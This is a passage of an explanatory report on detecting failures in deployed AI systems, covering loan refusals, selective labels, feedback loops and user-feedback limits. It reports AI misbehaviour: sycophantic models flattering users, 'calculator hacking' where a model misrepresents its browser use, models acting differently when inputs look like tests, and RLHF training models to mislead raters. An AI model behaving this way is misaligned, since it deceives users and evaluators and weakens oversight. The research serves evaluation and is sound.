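# How Failures in Deployed AI Systems Are Detected, and Why Feedback Differs Between Chatbots and Decision Systems

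## What counts as a failure, and who is in a position to notice it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can pass its developer's tests and still make mistakes once people rely on it. Those mistakes come to light when users rate answers or complain, people appeal decisions, statistical alarms go off, auditors examine the system, or courts and journalists take up individual cases. How well these channels work depends heavily on the kind of system. A conversational system, such as ChatGPT or the assistant on an airline's website, answers users directly, so they read each output and can object at once. A consequential decision system makes or shapes a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a job interview or pay for medical treatment. That person often sees only the result and may not know that a model was involved.

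A system counts as deployed once it does at least some of its real work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) dates the post-deployment period from that point. The operator is the organisation that runs the system. It may not be the developer, since a bank, for example, may buy its credit model from a vendor.

### Wrong outputs, lasting faults and wrong goals

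*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. The presumed cause of a failure is a fault, which can lie dormant until something triggers it. Definitions of "error" vary. Avižienis and colleagues use the word for the bad internal state that a fault produces, whereas in the international standard behind *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the error comes first, often as a human mistake, and the fault follows. In ordinary speech an error is just a wrong output, and that meaning is sufficient for discussing detection.

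A single wrong output may be due to chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can answer a question correctly for one customer and wrongly for the next although nobody has changed anything. A lasting fault produces wrong outputs repeatedly, for example because the chatbot draws on an out-of-date policy document. One complaint cannot show whether there is such a fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accumulation of similar reports may indicate a system-level problem even though one person's bad experience need not.

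A system can also work exactly as designed but towards the wrong goal. The 2004 definition includes this as a failure, since the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Suppose a bank cares about whether loans are repaid but has its model predict late payment. The model could be very accurate and still turn away people who would pay late but in full. Checking the model against its specification would not reveal this problem.

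People can also disagree about what the specification should have been. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice agencies use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk of reoffending in every group. Both sides were looking at the same data, and whether COMPAS had failed depended on which standard one thought it should meet.

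### Why tests before release leave the question open

Most tests leave out the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study then had 1,298 people in the UK work through the same scenarios. Those using one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some did not mention all the symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted this result. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that users omit, but an exam would not show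 whether they are.

Outputs also vary more than a short test can show. In the same experiment, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that testers can miss rare failures even when their questions perfectly resemble real ones, because a deployed model may receive orders of magnitude more queries than they sent.

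OpenAI has tried to narrow these gaps by testing new models on real conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies. The method is attractive partly because its material looks like real use, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. When the team had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, the model labelled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

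When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But at least one forecast was far too low. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast (35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations instead of 1.7). Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering could presumably reduce. Rare failures are a harder problem, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

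Drift, a change in a system's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes, can make even a perfectly accurate model less accurate while its code stays the same. For example, a lending model trained in a boom will have to assess applicants in a recession, and people adapt their behaviour to the outputs they get. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of a single ChatGPT model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison.

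### From an error to its correction

Some errors will first appear in use. They will remain unless someone sees the output, recognises it as wrong and reports it, and the operator then traces the cause and acts on it.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path from injury to dispute into naming (realising that one has suffered harm), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). In their example, shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers came to see their breathing as a problem. Felstiner and his colleagues argued that most injuries drop out at these early stages, before they are reported to any institution. If they are right, a low number of complaints is poor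 evidence that a system works well.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds a million conversations and makes an error in 1% of them, or 10,000. Of the people affected, 20% (2,000) notice the error, and 1% of those report it. The operator receives 20 reports, one for every 500 errors.

The operator cannot work out the error rate from that number. The number of reports equals the number of conversations multiplied by the error rate, the share of people who notice an error and the share of those who report it, and the operator knows only the number of conversations. Twenty reports would also arrive if the chatbot erred in 4% of conversations and only 5% of people noticed. If just one in 10,000 customers who got a correct answer complained anyway, the operator would also receive 99 mistaken complaints, mixed in with the valid reports.

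The invented 1% is a plausible size. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 developers using a coding assistant called Cider Chat rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, over nine weeks. The comparison is loose because those ratings include praise and the total includes good turns.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives operators a reason for caution about relying on a second model instead of users to find errors. In the experiment, a model deliberately damaged good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect. The same model and a smaller one then revised the damaged answers, with and without a comment on what was wrong. Where only the revision made with the comment repaired the damage, a strong judging model shown both revisions preferred the repaired one in 80.9% of cases when the smaller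 model had written them, but in only 54.6% when the larger one had. Errors that a capable model fails to fix without help are apparently also harder for a judging model to spot. The comments came from the model that had done the damage, so the experiment measures the value of an accurate complaint but not how often real users make one.

Even when a failure is reported, someone still has to find its cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, usually with software tools), found that weak error handling and sparse logs made simple coding mistakes hard for developers to diagnose. Users and independent researchers can seldom help much, since they usually see little of the system beyond its inputs and outputs. The operator can inspect and change the system but, as Dai and colleagues note, can also choose to ignore what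 the reports show.

### A refund rule and a refused loan

How far an error gets along this path depends on who sees the output, who can judge it, how soon the correct answer is known, who can report the error, and whether the operator benefits from knowing about it. Two examples of errors are a chatbot inventing a refund rule and a lending model rejecting an applicant who would have repaid.

| | Chatbot invents a refund rule | Lending model refuses a sound applicant |
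|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output? | The customer, word for word | The loan officer sees a score; the applicant sees a refusal |
| Who can judge it? | Anyone who compares it with the company's policy | Nobody with confidence, since the score is a prediction |
| How soon does the truth arrive? | When the customer claims the refund | Usually never |
| Who can report it? | The customer, with a screenshot | The applicant, who has little to show beyond the refusal |
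| Does the operator gain from knowing? | A correction heads off further disputes, but admitting the error may cost money | It could win back good customers, but might also uncover grounds for a lawsuit |

The refund case has a real counterpart in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt applied within a week, and on 5 February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the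 issue so that it could update the chatbot. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act knows of it. Counted from Moffatt's conversation to the screenshot, it was about three months, though the fault may well have been older.

People who see an AI system's output may not be able to assess it, even when the right answer is one click away. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer but linked to a page with the correct rule, and the airline relied on this in its defence. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and in February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

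The invented rule was also generous, so Moffatt tried to use it, and the airline's refusal exposed the mistake. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no reduced fare existed, a customer would have had no reason to apply and probably would not have found out. Chatbots, too, can therefore produce silent failures, which set off no automatic alarm and come to light only through a complaint, an audit or a manual check.

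When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, usually nothing reveals the mistake. A bad loan shows up in the bank's books as a default, but a good loan that the bank never made leaves no repayment record, a gap that statisticians call selective labels. Refused applicants may be sure they could have repaid, but they don't know how the model treated anyone else, so no single applicant could see that it was refusing one group more than others. Dai and colleagues imagine a nonprofit that gathers reports from a bank's applicants and looks for a group with a disproportionate rate of refusals, such as Black applicants in good financial health.

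### The user and the person affected

The term "user feedback" is misleading in the lending case because the user is the loan officer. Avižienis and colleagues define a user as whoever receives the system's service, and the service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. By that definition, the applicant is not a user. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, a guide from the US standards agency, also lists affected individuals separately from end users and notes that they do not necessarily interact with the system.

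The separation would matter less if users reliably spoke up for the people affected, but they only sometimes do. A doctor who sees both the patient and the model's recommendation may catch a mistake that the patient could not. But *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), which distinguishes "decision makers" from "decision subjects", warns that decision makers do not always have an incentive to take the subjects' side. A loan officer who overrides a refusal may be blamed if the borrower later defaults, while one who follows the score risks little. A feedback button on the officer's screen would collect the officer's opinion of the model, which could be favourable for years while creditworthy applicants were refused loans.

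Some systems fall between the chatbot and the lending model. A coding agent writes software that its user can run and test, so many of its errors appear within minutes, though a test catches only what its writer thought to check. Passengers and other road users don't know how a self-driving car's software makes decisions, but they can see a crash, and the operator can hardly overlook one. A badly judged manoeuvre that doesn't cause a collision is much easier to miss.

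## Why a decision system's record hides many of its own errors

A bank checking its lending model usually starts with its own records of applications, decisions and repayments. Even complete and accurate records can mislead it. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, its decisions can change the outcomes it was trying to predict, and it may wait a year or more for the outcomes it does see.

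### The missing outcomes

Let D = 1 if the bank approves an application and D = 0 if it refuses, and let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and Y = 0 if they would default. The bank observes Y only when D = 1. This is the selective-labels gap, whose name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. One of the paper's examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) points out that hiring has the same structure, because an employer never sees how the candidates it rejected would have done the job.

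Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a loan, the bank approves 6,000 of them, and 5% of those borrowers default.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (6,000) | 5,700 | 300 |
| Refused (4,000) | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of all applicants who would repay is

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0) = 0.95 × 0.6 + q × 0.4,

where q is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Nothing in the record pins down q. If it is 0, the bank refused no sound applicant, and 57% of all applicants would repay. If it is 1, the bank wrongly refused 4,000 people, and the share is 97%. Another million applications under the same rules would not narrow this range, since the bank would know as little about the new refusals as about the old ones.

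The visible part of the record can improve even as the bank turns away more good customers. Suppose the bank's old rules would approve 6,000 applicants, 300 of whom would default. Stricter rules refuse 1,000 of those applicants, including 850 who would have repaid. Defaults fall to 150, and the default rate falls from 5% to 3%. A manager who watches only the default rate would see this improvement but not the 850 good customers the bank lost. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much the bank earns on a good loan and loses on a bad one.

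D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower defaulted. But he had no way to check the model's choice when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

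Selective labels also distort a lender's accuracy figures. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that testing a credit model on accepted clients overstates how well it will do on all applicants, because the lender had already rated the accepted clients as least risky. Training has a related flaw. The lender wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that a person with recorded facts X will repay. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a human had already judged the person acceptable.

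A bank knows which outcomes it is missing. Hospital data can hide which ones are missing, because researchers often record untested patients as not having the disease. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the effect of doctors also testing some groups less than others, and cite evidence that doctors under-test women for cardiovascular disease. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a heart condition, and doctors test 80 of the men and 50 of the women. A model that correctly flagged all 200 patients would appear to have raised 20 false alarms among the men and 50 among the women. Retraining the model to remove these apparent errors would teach it to overlook sick women.

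### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction that a patient will fall ill may lead a doctor to prevent the illness, while an estimate of the calories in a meal does not change the meal. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates tasks by whether the decision can influence the outcome, and finds that the labels in the data are open to more kinds of bias when it can.

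The clearest cases come from medicine. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The clinician sees the predicted risk and decides whether to discharge the patient with a follow-up appointment within five days. If clinicians trust the model, the patients it rates as high-risk are the most likely to get the appointment.

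In a hypothetical example, such a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk of an event such as readmission. The forecast is correct, and 40 of them would have the event without treatment. The hospital treats all 100, which halves the risk, so only 20 have it. The model's positive predictive value, the share of its positive findings that turn out to be correct, now appears to be 20%, when it would have been 40% without treatment. An analyst who compared the forecast with the record would conclude that the model had forecast twice the true risk.

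Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without treatment and Y(1) the outcome with it. Among flagged patients, P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.4 and P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.2. Each patient has only one of the two outcomes, and the hospital treated everyone it flagged, so the record contains no information about Y(0) for this group. The record would be the same if the model were wrong, the untreated risk were 20% and the treatment did nothing. The hospital would want to keep the model in the first case and replace it in the second, but it could not distinguish the two by counting events.

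Retraining on these data could turn the misreading into a real failure, because the new model would estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If that were below the threshold for a flag, the hospital would stop treating them, and the number of events would return to 40.

Feng and colleagues note that negative predictive value, the share of "low risk" predictions that prove correct, tends by contrast to look too good. For example, clinicians may book follow-up for some patients whom the model wrongly rated low risk, and so prevent the readmissions that would have exposed its mistakes. An automatic alarm that ignores these effects, whether a CUSUM chart or a check on a sepsis model (both discussed in a later section), can go off when the model is sound or fail to go off when it has deteriorated.

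A risk model looks most accurate when nobody acts on its predictions, which suggests that accuracy is the wrong thing to check on its own. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that operators should treat a prediction system as an intervention and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. It cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. By contrast, an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. Checking how many flagged students went on to drop out could not have produced either result.

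### Predictions that produce their own evidence

When people act on a correct prediction and prevent the event, the model looks wrong. Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look accurate, by making the predicted event more likely to happen or just more likely to be recorded. The standard example is predictive policing, in which police use a model's crime forecasts to decide where to patrol.

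Two hypothetical districts each have 100 drug offences a month, which police discover mainly by patrolling. For historical reasons, the northern district gets 60% of the patrols and the southern one 40%, and officers record 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on those figures forecasts 50% more crime in the north and recommends giving it 60% of the patrols. Next month officers again record 30 and 20, so the forecast matches the record even though the two districts have the same amount of crime. If police instead send 80% of patrols to the north, they may record 40 offences there and 10 in the south, and the forecast will seem to have understated the gap between the districts.

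The strength of such a loop depends on how crimes enter the record. Victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is near, so a model trained on reported burglaries gets evidence that doesn't depend on where it recommends patrols. The loop is much stronger for crimes found through searches, because officers choose whom to search. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* therefore treats predicting crime from stop-and-frisk records as a selection bias problem and includes a variable for whether the police searched each driver.

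Loops of this kind also occur outside policing. Feng and colleagues warn that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because a model rated them as likely to need it. In lending, one refusal can contribute to the next. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) studied a South African lender that gave some rejected applicants, chosen at random, a second chance. Those applicants were more likely than the other rejected applicants to have a credit score 15 to 27 months later. A lender that treats a missing score as a warning sign could then refuse applicants again because an earlier refusal had helped to keep them without one.

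### Waiting for the outcome

Some outcomes can be observed, but only long after the decision. If a bank judges its model by whether borrowers default within 12 months, it cannot fully assess a loan until a year after making it. Suppose a software update on 1 January makes the model approve too many risky applicants. The results for January's loans will not be complete until the following January or February. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a year, it will have made roughly 10,000 decisions with the faulty model by then.

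Public agencies can wait even longer for outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether a child spent any time in an official out-of-home placement in the 730 days after the call. The hotline receives over 15,000 calls a year, so a county that relied on this outcome alone would handle about 30,000 more calls before it had the full result of any one call.

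The bank can look at early signs such as a missed first payment, which appear within weeks. But these signs don't measure default itself, since a borrower who pays the first instalment late may still repay in full, and one who pays it on time may default in month ten. Counting the defaults so far gives too low a figure, because some borrowers who will eventually default have not yet done so. Early repayment also shortens the period in which the bank could have observed a default.

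By the time a bank learns whether its loans were repaid, it may have replaced the model that approved them, or the economy may have changed. The results are then little help in judging the model it uses now. Waiting will eventually show how the bank's loans turned out, but it won't fix the problem of selective labels. Even after ten years, the bank won't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

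### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have developed methods, called reject inference, to estimate the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes versions that extend a model from approved to refused applicants, or that give some approved applicants more weight. For instance, if a bank approved one in ten self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, it could count each of those borrowers ten times.

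That calculation works only if the approved person was typical of the ten. Statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random" when the decision depended only on recorded facts, so that approved and refused people with the same recorded facts are equally likely to repay. Kozodoi and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which a lender may reject someone with a favourable model score because of a court judgment over debt that is missing from the model's data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants also have private reasons for accepting or declining a lender's terms. Some approved people therefore leave no repayment record either.

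Weighting also requires overlap, meaning the bank must have approved at least some people of every kind. If it never lends to applicants under 21, there are no approved applicants in that group to count more than once. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on missing-at-random outcomes and overlap to get exact answers about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. It gives only a range of possible answers when a decision-maker, such as a judge, may have used unrecorded information.

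Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference properly because their data included loans that a real lender had approved at random. They concluded that the method had "modest potential" to improve a credit model. They gained more by changing how they evaluated the model. Their evaluation method combines the known outcomes of accepted clients with prior knowledge about how often rejected ones would default. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. But a lender with a poor idea of how often its rejected applicants would default cannot expect the same gain.

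De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' judgement as the true outcome in cases where practically every expert would have decided the same way. To find these cases, their method predicts how likely a human is to make the decision that reveals the outcome, and selects those where the probability is below a small threshold (they used 5%). In the Allegheny data this made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. In a partly simulated version with many such calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly, but a test restricted to observed outcomes did not reveal this.

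This approach can fail because experts can agree and still be wrong. If every loan officer refuses applicants from a certain neighbourhood out of prejudice, the method will record all of those applicants as defaulters, and the prejudice will become part of the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave it to future work. Their assumption that experts are right when they agree is easier to accept when doctors rule out a condition that a patient plainly does not have than when officials predict how strangers will behave.

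Disagreement between decision-makers can be more informative. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 700. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a technique called contraction for this situation. An analyst takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. The analyst can then compare how many of the remaining 700 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 700 did. According to Chen and colleagues, this work and a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues showed that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. But the comparison can't extend beyond the lenient judge's release rate, so analysts learn nothing about the 100 defendants that judge detained.

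The same idea can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. For example, two loan officers are each randomly assigned 1,000 applicants. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 480 repay, and the lenient officer approves 700, of whom 640 repay. The lenient officer made 200 more loans and got 160 more repayments, so about 80% of the applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve would repay. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one did. It doesn't cover the 300 in every 1,000 applicants whom both would refuse.

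To extend the 80% to all applicants with the same recorded facts, an analyst must make a much stronger assumption, that hidden traits affecting repayment are unrelated to the size of the gap between the officers' approval rates. This assumption fails if the lenient officer's extra approvals go mainly to people who make a good impression in person and such people are also more reliable. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong and derive bounds for when they do not hold.

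Bounds give up on a single answer and report every value consistent with the data. The 57% to 97% in the lending example is a bound of this sort. D'Amour, discussing a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how wide such a range becomes when a lender compares a proposed AI system with its loan officers:

width = (1 + c) × P(officers refuse and the AI would approve),

where c is the cost of wrongly refusing someone relative to the cost of wrongly approving someone. If the AI would approve 500 of the 4,000 refused applicants, the uncertain cases are 5% of the total. Should all 500 default, the AI would have made 500 mistakes that the officers avoided. Should all 500 repay, the officers made 500 mistakes that the AI would have avoided. With c = 1, the difference between their error rates is therefore uncertain over a range of 10 percentage points. A system that makes nearly the same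 decisions as the officers has a narrow range, and one that would greatly widen access to credit has a wide one. Evidence from appeals, the subject of a later section, can sometimes narrow it.

An operator can learn more from a randomised trial in which people still make every decision, some with advice from an AI system and some without. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group. Officers without the AI approve 600, of whom 570 repay, and officers with it approve 650, of whom 625 repay. Random assignment gives the two groups about the same number of sound applicants, though nobody knows that number. Since 55 more of them got loans in the AI group, about 55 fewer must have been wrongly refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds if a loan turns out the same whether or not an AI advised on it, and if one applicant's loan does not affect another's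 repayment. The trial shows which way of deciding is better, but not how many sound applicants officers still refuse with or without the AI.

### Approving some of the refused at random

A bank can find out directly whether refused applicants would repay by lending to some of them. In the original example, the bank could draw 80 names at random from the 4,000 it refused and offer them loans on its usual terms. If 60 repay, the estimate of q is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 80), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 75% ± 9.5 points, or roughly 2,600 to 3,400 of the 4,000 refused applicants, whereas the record alone is consistent with any number from 0 to 4,000.

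This method works without knowing why the officers refused anyone, because the applicants are chosen at random. But the bank has to stick to the random selection, the applicants have to take the loans, and the results aren't known until the loans have run their course. The bank also has to absorb 20 defaults. Studying smaller groups equally well would take more loans. If eight of the 80 borrowers came from one minority and six repaid, the margin of error for that minority would be about 30 points either way. The result also wouldn't prove that the bank's policy was foolish, since a group in which one person in four defaults may be unprofitable at the bank's interest rate even though the other three repay.

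Karlan and Zinman persuaded a South African lender to approve a random selection of borderline applicants it would otherwise have rejected. The company normally rejected half of its new applicants and charged the rest an annual rate of 200%, and about 20% of new borrowers defaulted. In the experiment, loan officers sorted the people they rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. For some of the borderline cases, the officer then received a computer-generated instruction, chosen at random, to approve or reject the loan. The extra loans appear to have made a profit, although a much smaller one than the company's ordinary loans, and that profit supported the managers' suspicion that their branches were too strict.

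The draw did not fully decide who got a loan. Officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk and approved only 53% of the applicants the computer told them to approve, so the repayment figures cover only people who had passed a further screening by the officers. The experiment also excluded applicants considered hopeless. It could therefore show that the lender's threshold was in the wrong place, but not how many creditworthy applicants the lender was refusing.

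One ethical objection to random approval is that the bank is experimenting on people. Borrowers who default may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the bank had reason to expect trouble when it first refused them. The lender in Karlan and Zinman's study did not tell applicants that part of the decision was random. The study also found more depression and stress among applicants offered a second chance. Random refusal seems worse, since it withholds a loan from someone the bank believes would repay.

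But the ordinary policy also harms people, and nobody finds out. A bank that has never tested its refusals does not know whether they protect anyone. In South Africa, people in the second-chance group were more likely to keep their jobs, had higher incomes and went hungry less often over the following six to twelve months, and the average effect across all measures was positive. A bank can limit the risk of testing by choosing borderline cases, keeping the loans small and telling applicants that it sometimes approves loans as a test.

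That reply is persuasive for small loans to borderline applicants. It is much weaker for bail, where someone released by mistake may injure a person who never agreed to take part. Random refusals are of little use for finding lending errors, because the bank already sees what happens to the people it approves. They would only help answer a different question, whether borrowing makes people better off.

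In medicine, by contrast, a hospital can learn the untreated risk of flagged patients only from those who go untreated. It can use patients whom clinicians happened not to treat, but must then assume that it has recorded every factor that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome. Feng and colleagues therefore also consider randomly assigning patients to a follow-up appointment or ordinary discharge. Doctors could defend this if they did not know whether the appointments worked, or did not have enough for everyone. They could hardly defend withholding a treatment already known to save lives, and in that case the hospital has to accept some uncertainty about its model.

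### Where chatbots have the same problem

A chatbot's operator has a great advantage over the bank because a reviewer can often check an answer at once, as with the airline's refund rule. The advantage is smaller when the answer is advice, because what the user does next also matters, and that usually happens outside the conversation.

In the medical experiment described earlier, a model told a participant with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room. A real patient might have thanked the chatbot, ended the chat and become gravely ill an hour later. The operator's log would look the same as if the patient's headache had gone away. The operator may therefore see no outcomes at all from this sort of advice, whereas a bank at least learns whether the applicants it approves repay their loans, though not whether those it rejects would have.

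Advice can also change the outcome, as treatment does. If a chatbot tells someone to go to hospital and doctors treat the problem in time, the harmless ending may make the warning look exaggerated. A mistake in tax advice may go unnoticed for a long time, until the authorities examine the return. Wrong advice not to act, like the hypothetical denial of a reduced fare described earlier, may never be discovered, which makes it the closest match to the refused loan.

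## Experiments on whether people notice AI errors

When records can't reveal an error, an operator depends on the people who see the system's output to notice it. How often they do is hard to measure in real use, because nobody has a list of the errors they missed. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how often participants accept them.

### Answers that agree with the user

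Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It may be harder for users to notice than an ordinary factual mistake, because they have little reason to check an answer that confirms what they already think.

To measure how common sycophancy is, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o, still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. Newer models may behave differently.

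The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 people in the US imagined that they were the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. An October 2025 preprint reported two of these experiments. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added the other, in which some participants believed that a human had written the reply.

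People who got a sycophantic reply became more convinced that they were right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined conflicts and 1.0 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return for advice. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

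These experiments do not show exactly how often people miss an error. No one had judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. But the imagined conflicts did have a verdict, though only from Reddit users, and participants preferred the answer that contradicted it.

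### How an A/B test can choose the worse chatbot

Companies often choose between two versions of a product with an A/B test, which has the same structure as these experiments. The company randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares the groups on some measure, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference must come from the versions themselves. But the version with the higher share of thumbs-up may not be more accurate, because users may reward other qualities.

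Suppose two groups of 1,000 users each try a different version of a chatbot, and every user rates the answer they get. In each group, 800 users ask factual questions and 200 ask about a dispute in which they are in the wrong. Version A answers 90% of the factual questions correctly and tells all 200 users with disputes that they are at fault. Version B answers 85% of the factual questions correctly and sides with all 200. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of correct factual answers, 40% of incorrect ones, 40% of answers that criticise them and 70% of answers that take their side.

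| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers (of 800) | 720 | 680 |
| Users at fault who are told so (of 200) | 200 | 0 |
| Good answers in total | 920 | 680 |
| Thumbs-up | 688 | 732 |

Version B loses 16 thumbs-up because of its extra factual mistakes but gains 60 by siding with users, so it wins the test despite giving 240 fewer good answers. Repeating the test with a million users would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

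The company can't rely on users to prevent this mistake by marking flattery down, because they often don't recognise it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Counting how many users come back would not help much either, because participants were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model. The company would need a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as expert grades for a sample of answers from each version. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which a later section describes, shows that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

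### Wrong answers that look right

Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that this "reward model" scores highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, this training may reward the model for being convincing.

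In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice errors made by two small models of the time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and could see the passage. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

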